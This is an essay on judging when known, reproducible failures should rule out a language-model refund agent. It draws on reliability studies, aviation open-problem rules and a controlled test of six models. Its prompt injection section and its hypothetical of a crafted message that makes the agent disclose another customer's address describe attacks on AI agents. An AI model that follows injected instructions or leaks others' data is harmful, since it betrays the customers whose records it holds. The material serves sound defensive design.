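| Reporting | Affected customers hear of an error within three days of its discovery |
| If reviewers fall short | The retailer assumes that review catches nothing, and limits the agent to refunds that meet the permitted rates without it |

If an agent has a 2% error rate, reviewers need to catch at least 75% of its errors to keep the rate of uncaught errors within the 0.5% limit. To test this, the retailer could plant 300 errors in the queue over a year. If reviewers caught 240 of them, the retailer could be 95% confident that they catch more than 75% of real errors, provided that the planted errors resembled real ones.

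Planting 300 errors would raise the share of wrong cases only from 2% to about 2.3%, so the test conditions would stay close to normal work. Planting more errors and giving immediate feedback might make the reviewers more alert, as balanced feedback did for users of the labelling app, but the measured catch rate would then hold only while the retailer kept planting errors at that rate. The retailer would also need to measure the catch rate again whenever the agent improved, since reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer.

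Reviewers alone could not realistically catch enough disclosures of customers' data to meet the limit. If the agent tried to disclose an address in one case in 10,000, reviewers who caught 70% of these attempts would still let three through each year, 30 times the permitted rate. They would have to catch 99% of the attempts, which would appear only about ten times in 100,000 cases. The retailer therefore needs the database restriction even if a person also reads the notes.

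## Should any reproducible failure rule a system out?

Testing will sometimes turn up a failure that the retailer's engineers can describe exactly and trigger at will. So far, such a failure has only counted towards the agent's failure rate. Kanagawa (2026), in *Deterministic Compliance Failures in Large Language Models*, proposes the much stricter rule that a model is "categorically unsuitable for autonomous deterministic automation" if it shows any one of seven kinds of failure in a controlled test, however capable it is in other ways.

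### A procedure from 1987

Kanagawa, an independent researcher in Japan, wrote a program in the 1980s that adjusts the settings of industrial controllers. In 2026 Kanagawa tried to rebuild it with help from a language model, mainly Google's Gemini Flash. The model kept changing logic that had to stay as specified, so Kanagawa finished the work alone and then tested whether language models could carry out the procedure at all.

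Six models received the specification as a PDF and had to follow it by reasoning, without writing code. The input is five percentages that describe how quickly a controlled quantity, such as a temperature, settles after a disturbance. The output is a correction to one of the controller's three settings. The procedure uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong to a category such as "big" to a degree between 0 and 1. In simplified form, it works like this:

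1. Find the table row for the percentage that the current stage uses.
2. Read which category has the highest degree in that row. The degree must be at least 0.8 in the first two stages and 0.7 in the last two.
3. Look up the correction for that category. If the result is valid, stop.
4. Otherwise go on to the second stage, and after that to the third or fourth, depending on which of two percentages is larger.
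5. If two categories tie at any stage, find the output row for each, average the row numbers and round up.

Each of the four test cases takes a different route through the stages. A model passed a case only if every step and the final number matched Kanagawa's own program.

| Model | Cases passed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 0 of 4 | Combined two categories when only one applied, ignored a tie, misread a table, used a row that doesn't exist |
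| Gemini Think | 3 of 4 | Used the neighbouring row and got 25 instead of 20 |
| Copilot Smart | 2 of 4 | Used the wrong row, and in another case carried on when it should have stopped |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3 of 4 | Noticed a tie but used only one category, and got 18 instead of 15 |
| ChatGPT Free | 3 of 4 | Chose a category whose degree was zero |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 4 | Nothing |

The models failed in nine of the 24 runs. Kanagawa argues that these failures aren't random, because a model that writes one token at a time has no built-in way to hold a looked-up value fixed, so a more likely-sounding value can replace it. On this view, more tests or better prompts wouldn't help, and a model that passes three cases out of four is as unsuitable as one that passes none.

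As written, the rule applies after a single failure. It is easier to defend for failures that recur, because a single failure might be an accident and the best arguments for the rule depend on recurrence.

### Why one known failure might be enough

A fixed procedure has one right answer, and ordinary software can produce it every time. Kanagawa's original program did so on MS-DOS. Replacing it with a model that was right 75% of the time would have made things worse, whatever else the model could do. This argument doesn't extend to tasks that no ordinary program can do, such as judging whether a customer's kettle arrived damaged, and Kanagawa limits the rule to deterministic tasks.

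A known defect will also keep causing failures until someone removes it. *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001) compares software with bridges. Up to a quarter of the iron railway bridges of the 1850s collapsed before engineers worked out the cause. Other branches of engineering have since nearly eliminated repeated failures. Hatton considers software the exception, partly because programmers often can't trace a failure to its cause. In August 1988, an Airbus A320 had trouble lowering its landing gear, and the crew saw a series of warnings, the last of which reported smoke in the toilets, though there was no fire there. At least one more incident followed in November, and the repair took another nine months.

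Failures are even harder to diagnose in a language model. Hatton judges the difficulty of diagnosis by how much a system's state changes between the fault and the visible failure, and by how well the system's messages record what happened in between. A model makes billions of calculations before it writes a wrong amount, and an engineer can't follow them back to a faulty line of code. Retraining the model or rewording its instructions may stop the failure from appearing in tests without removing its cause.

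An average failure rate also doesn't show who is affected. Suppose the agent rejects every claim from customers with an apostrophe in their surname. Its overall failure rate might be 0.3%, but every claim Mrs O'Brien makes will fail. If the retailer knows this and deploys the agent anyway, her rejection is no longer an accident. The retailer has decided to turn her away, and the agent's success with other customers doesn't justify that.

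Finally, the rule is hard to weaken. A manager under pressure can find reasons to raise a permitted failure rate from 0.5% to 1%, but will struggle to explain away a demonstration in which the system fails every time.

### What 24 runs can show

Kanagawa's experiment supports the rule much less than these arguments do. Each model had one scored attempt at each case, and Kanagawa reports a second trial for only two of the models. One of them, Gemini Flash, failed all four cases both times. If each run failed independently with the same probability, eight failures in eight runs would put that probability above 69% with 95% confidence, so its failures probably recur.

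ChatGPT failed one case twice, choosing the same wrong category each time. The first time it ignored the category's degree of zero, and the second time it noted the zero but then gave the degree as 1. That looks like a persistent tendency, but a model with a 22% chance of failing would fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. The study gives no evidence on whether the other three models' four failures are persistent.

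Six of the seven failure types appeared only once, which Kanagawa treats as a sign of stable behaviour. A failure seen only once can't show stability. The count of seven also depends on how finely one sorts the failures. Gemini Flash ignored a tie, while Copilot Think Deeper noticed one but used a single category. Both left out the same averaging step, but Kanagawa counts two types.

The prompt may have caused one of the failures. Copilot Smart carried on after it should have stopped, and explained that the answer format always requires a "ΔKi label". The published format does require one at every step. Kanagawa calls the explanation a rationalisation, but a clearer format might have prevented the error. Some of the misread rows could also have come from how the software extracted tables from the PDF.

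Claude Sonnet 4.6 is evidence against the claim that the cause is architectural, because it also writes one token at a time and passed every case. Kanagawa suggests that Sonnet's training may have put more weight on following instructions. That is plausible, but if training can make the difference, it is hard to argue that fine-tuning is unlikely to help the other models.

Sonnet's perfect score is itself weak evidence. Leaving out Gemini Flash, the other five models passed 15 of their 20 runs, or 75%. If all five had exactly that chance of passing each case, the probability that at least one would pass all four is

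1 − (1 − 0.75⁴)⁵ ≈ 85%

The results don't show that Sonnet differs from the other four at all, let alone that it works in what Kanagawa calls "a fundamentally different mode". Four passes are compatible with a failure probability as high as 53%. A buyer who applied the rule to this table would reject five models and trust the sixth based on four runs of one task.

Kanagawa advises treating the model as a drafting assistant and having a separate layer verify its output before anything acts on it. This practical advice is better supported than the rule. For the controller procedure, Kanagawa's own program could verify the output, but anyone who has that program has little need for the model.

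### Faults that hardly ever matter

Even with perfect evidence, the rule would have a problem, because a reproducible failure may almost never happen in practice. Edward Adams's 1984 IBM study, which Zhao cites, found faults that surface once in 5,000 years. According to Hatton's summary of the same data, about 2% of the faults caused most of the failures. The rule would treat those faults and the 5,000-year faults the same. An engineer who found a 5,000-year fault by reading the code, and could trigger it at will, would have to withdraw the product.

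Repairing such a fault may even make the system less reliable. Hatton, citing Adams, notes that one in seven corrections was itself faulty. Removing a fault that causes a failure once every 5,000 years prevents 0.0002 failures a year. If one repair in seven introduces a new fault, the repair is worthwhile only if the new faults, on average, each cause less than one failure in about 700 years.

A rare fault matters more when more copies of the system are running. A fault that makes one machine fail once in 5,000 years will cause about one failure a year across 5,000 machines. If the refund agent always mishandles one request in 100 million, the retailer can expect one such failure in 1,000 years. Ten thousand shops of the same size, all using the same model, can expect ten a year between them, so the model's provider can't reasonably ignore the fault even though a single retailer can.

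Since frequent faults show up early, Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, can calculate an upper limit on the failures that undiscovered faults will cause. A fault that causes failures at a rate λ has a chance of e^(−λt) of going unnoticed for a time t. Its expected contribution to later failures is therefore λ × e^(−λt). If λ is high, someone has probably found the fault already, and if λ is low, it contributes little. The worst case lies in between, at λ = 1/t, so for N faults

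expected failure rate after time t ≤ N / (2.718 × t)

Suppose the refund agent starts with 100 reproducible faults, and engineers correct each one the first time it causes a failure. After 100,000 cases, the remaining faults should cause at most about 37 failures in the next 100,000. If engineers need ten failures to diagnose a fault, the bound rises to about 370.

The formula assumes that someone notices every failure, but people don't notice every overpayment. It also assumes that correcting one fault doesn't affect the others. This is risky to assume when the correction is a new instruction to a language model, because the wording may change how the model handles unrelated requests. It is safer to assume when engineers correct the fault with a rule in the surrounding software.

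Bishop and Bloomfield also consider a program with infinitely many faults, each infinitely small. Testing and repair would never reduce its failure rate. Agent B, which fails at random on 1% of runs, is similar, because fixing its behavior on any particular input would not noticeably reduce its failure rate.

### Excluding what is known to fail

A rule against only failures that recur would reject Agent A, which always fails on the same 1% of inputs, and accept Agent B, whose failures don't recur. The retailer would usually be better off with Agent A. If Agent A's failures were all foreign-currency orders, software could send those 1,000 cases a year to employees at £3 each. The employees would get about ten of them wrong, and the agent would handle the other 99,000 correctly. With Agent B, the retailer wouldn't know which cases to send, so it would still have about 1,000 failures a year.

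Excluding the failing requests works only if software can recognise them before the agent acts. Suppose testers find ten messages that always fail and have nothing obvious in common. The retailer could block those ten, but next year's customers will write different ones. Testers could reproduce the failures they had found, but the retailer couldn't predict new ones in use, so Agent A would have no advantage over Agent B.

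The rule also gives suppliers a reason to test less. If two suppliers sell the same agent, and it always fails on one request in 1,000, the supplier that tests 100 random requests has a 90% chance of finding no failures. The supplier that tests 3,000 has a 95% chance of finding at least one and losing the sale.

Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe how a list of known faults can be misleading. In two releases of a large commercial system, almost all the faults testers found before release were in modules that then caused almost no trouble in use. They think a high count of faults found before release is more likely to reflect extensive testing than poor quality, although they had no data on testing effort to confirm this.

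A buyer could remove the incentive by making every supplier run the same 3,000 random tests. But passing them all would show only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, so the rule would become a limit on the failure rate, the kind of standard it was meant to replace.

### Known defects in aircraft and cars

Kanagawa describes zero tolerance as the standard in safety-critical engineering. It is a fair description of the aim, but aviation regulators do approve systems with known defects. Under FAA's *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022), the manufacturer sorts every problem that is still open at the time of approval into at least four classes:

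| Class | Effect of the problem |
|---|---|
| Significant | Could lead to a major, hazardous or catastrophic failure condition, or affect compliance with operating rules |
| Functional | Affects, or could affect, how something works |
| Process | A departure from the development process that can't affect safety or function |
| Life cycle data | A deficiency in a document or other development record |

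The manufacturer needs to fix a problem before approval only if it is significant and its effect on safety has not been sufficiently mitigated or justified. The manufacturer should record the conditions under which each open problem occurs and, for the first two classes, any restriction on use. The guidance is voluntary, and the FAA has harmonised it with its European equivalent, EASA's *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020).

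Two details would transfer well to language models. Before a company counts a safeguard that someone else controls, it has to check the safeguard with them. And an equipment maker has to treat a problem as significant if it might be significant in any installation. A model provider that doesn't know what its customers use the model for would likewise have to assume that a problem is significant, and the retailer could relax that assumption only by showing that its own payment system limits the harm.

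Companies can abuse such tolerance. According to Patmos' *How AMC/AC 20-189 Stops “Un-Accomplishment Summaries”*, many applicants used to submit long lists of unresolved and unsorted problems. Patmos, a consultancy that works on such approvals, has an interest in the subject, but the complaint is plausible.

In its guidance, the FAA also expects the manufacturer to find the underlying technical cause of every significant or functional problem. Engineers often cannot do this for a language model, but they can partly make up for it by testing many variations of the failing input until they know which kinds of input cause the failure. Until then, they should assume that the failure affects more cases than the one they found.

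American car recalls follow a similar logic after the sale. A manufacturer that discovers a safety defect has to notify owners and repair it for free, but can ask the regulator for an exemption if the defect is inconsequential to safety. Owners usually keep driving until the repair, and the manufacturer tells them to stop only for the most dangerous defects. A retailer has less excuse for running an agent with a serious defect, because it can switch the agent off in a minute and give the cases to employees.

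### When an attacker chooses the input

The rule is strongest where someone can cause the failure on purpose. In the formula p = Σ P(x) × q(x), ordinary customers determine how often each input occurs. An attacker who finds an input that fails can send nothing else, so the probability that matters becomes

p under attack = the largest q(x) among the inputs that the attacker can find

If the agent mishandles one ordinary request in 10 million, the retailer can expect one failure every 100 years. Despite the low average failure rate, someone who knew how to write that request could cause 100 failures in a night.

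Prompt injection is the best-known example. An attacker places text that reads like an instruction inside something the model processes, such as an email, and the model may follow it. In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compared this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* explains that developers train models to give real instructions priority over text that resembles them, but that the underlying technology "inherently does not distinguish between the two".

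Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* quotes the NCSC as saying that prompt injection attacks "may never be totally mitigated", though the agency doesn't claim to have proved that the problem is permanent. The Record reports that the agency advises treating the attacks as a residual risk and managing them through careful design, building and operation, which might mean limiting what companies use the models for.

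If all current models have this weakness, Kanagawa's rule would exclude every agent that reads text from outsiders, including any agent that handles refund requests. The agency's comparison with a "confused deputy" suggests a less drastic answer. A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the person making a request and can be tricked into using it on that person's behalf. The harm depends on the difference in authority, so a customer who manipulates the refund agent gains very little if the agent has only that customer's rights.

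Reproducibility is also a poor test for failures caused by an attacker, who can easily resend a message that works on only 1% of attempts. A developer's report that its model resists 99% of attempts is therefore useful for comparing models but is little help in predicting whether a determined attacker would succeed.

Ludvigsen (2025), in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, reaches a similar conclusion from European security law, arguing that language models conflict with good security practice and make it hard to meet duties to trace what a system did. Ludvigsen proposes adding secondary systems around the model, going beyond the legal minimum for security, and not using language models in certain situations. Some of the evidence is out of date, including studies from 2022 and 2023 that found GitHub's Copilot weak at programming, but the traceability objection doesn't depend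 on how well a model programs.

### A ban for weapons

In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings argues that governments and other organisations should prohibit the use of generative AI, including language models, to control, direct, guide or govern any weapon. The ban would last until engineers could predict hallucinations, which are false outputs stated as fact. She would apply the same reasoning to any system whose failure could injure or kill someone.

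Cummings rates AI systems on two scales, how likely a failure is to cause serious injury or death and how much the output varies for the same input. She places generative AI in weapons at the top of both, but considers the technology arguably mature for back-office work, and mentions chatbots already used to refund credit card payments.

She doesn't think human supervisors would solve the problem. They would have seconds to decide, and a stream of false information would overload them and make them more likely to accept whatever the system recommended. She cites evidence from self-driving cars, where braking for objects that weren't there caused about twice as many accidents as failing to detect real ones.

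Cummings largely agrees with the objection that systems improve only through real use. She proposes physical test ranges, where developers could expose systems to realistic conditions without endangering the public, and a national research programme on hallucinations.

Parts of her case are out of date. Many of her figures, such as a 12% success rate in planning, come from GPT-4, and current models are far more capable. She also writes that neural networks give different outputs every time they run, but the batch-invariant kernels described earlier can make a language model give the same output for the same input every time. Consistency also wouldn't make a weapon safer if it mistook the same kind of lorry for a tank every time.

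Her conclusion about weapons doesn't need those claims. A mistake can kill people and nobody can reverse it, an enemy has every reason to search for inputs that fool the system, and there may be no time for a second check. Even a very low failure rate in trials would be poor evidence of how the system would perform against such an enemy.

Cummings and Kanagawa also disagree about what would make a system acceptable. For Kanagawa, a failure that engineers can identify and reproduce is grounds for rejection. Cummings would lift her ban once engineers could tell when failures were likely. In her example, if shadows in tunnels made a car detect objects that weren't there, the car could use brighter headlights in tunnels. Cummings seems right on this point, because people can guard against a failure only if they know when to expect it.

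### A graded test

A better rule would ask what a known failure can do in the system as a whole. Five questions cover most of what matters:

| Question | Reasons to tolerate the failure | Reasons to rule the system out |
|---|---|---|
| How severe is it? | The loss is small and the retailer can make it good | The harm is lasting |
| How often does the trigger occur in permitted use? | Rarely, according to actual records | Often, or nobody knows |
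| Could an attacker exploit it? | Nobody gains from causing it | Outsiders can try repeatedly and profit |
| Would anyone notice in time? | Software sees it before the action takes effect | The case looks normal |
| What would stop it outside the model? | A tested barrier that doesn't share the cause | Only an instruction to the model |

The answers about frequency and barriers combine into an estimate for the year:

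failures that get through = cases with the trigger × chance that the agent fails on them × share that the barriers miss

The retailer adds this to the other failures in the same severity class and compares the total with the limit for that class. If an attacker could exploit the failure, the first number should be the most attempts the system would allow, because ordinary use doesn't show how often an attacker would try. If nobody would notice the failure, the retailer should assume it happens more often than estimated.

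If the total is above the limit, the retailer can first try to repair the fault, block the wrong action or exclude the kind of request that triggers it. It should reject the agent if none of these brings the total below the limit. An easy repair is worth making even when the total is already below the limit.

### Three failures of the refund agent

Suppose testers find three failures in the refund agent. It rejects every claim for an order placed on 29 February, because it treats the date as invalid. It gets 55% of foreign-currency refunds wrong, always on the same kinds of order. One unusual form of message makes it look up another customer's address and include it in the reply. All three failures are reproducible, so under the strict rule any one of them would be enough to reject the agent.

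| | 29 February | Foreign currency | Another customer's address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures a year in ordinary use | None in 2027, about 270 in 2028 | 550 | 0.01 |
| Permitted a year for the whole class | 500 | 500 | 0.1 |
| Could an attacker gain? | No | Yes, from overpayments | Yes |
| Who would notice? | Most of the customers affected | Few of those who receive too much | Probably nobody |
| Decision | Deploy, and repair before February 2028 | Deploy without these orders | Don't deploy until the database limits access |

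The leap-day failure can't occur until 2028, and customers who lose a refund will usually complain. The retailer can deploy the agent now and have ordinary software check the dates. It needs a deadline for adding that check, because the agent's other errors already use up most of the limit, and another 270 errors would exceed it.

The foreign-currency failure alone exceeds the limit. If employees take over those 1,000 orders, the agent's wrong amounts fall from 1,000 a year to 450, which is just within the limit. The software that diverts the orders should read the currency from the order record, not from the customer's message. Otherwise, a fraudster who noticed that refunds in one currency were too high could describe the order as domestic. Once ordinary code does the conversion and has passed its tests, the agent can handle these orders again.

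A person looking for a former partner's address could deliberately send the message that triggers the address failure today, although this failure looks like the least serious of the three when judged by ordinary use. If ordinary customers write such a message once in 10 million requests, it would cause one disclosure in 100 years, a tenth of the rate the retailer permits. Because someone can send the message on purpose, the agent is unsafe to deploy while it can open other people's accounts. If the database opens only the logged-in customer's account, the message reveals only the sender's own address, and the retailer can deploy the agent even though the model still has the weakness.

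Gift orders would need a separate decision, because a refund may involve both the buyer's and the recipient's records. Either of them could then use the message to get the other's address, and the restriction to one customer's account would no longer work. The retailer should leave gift refunds to employees unless it can hide the addresses from the agent.
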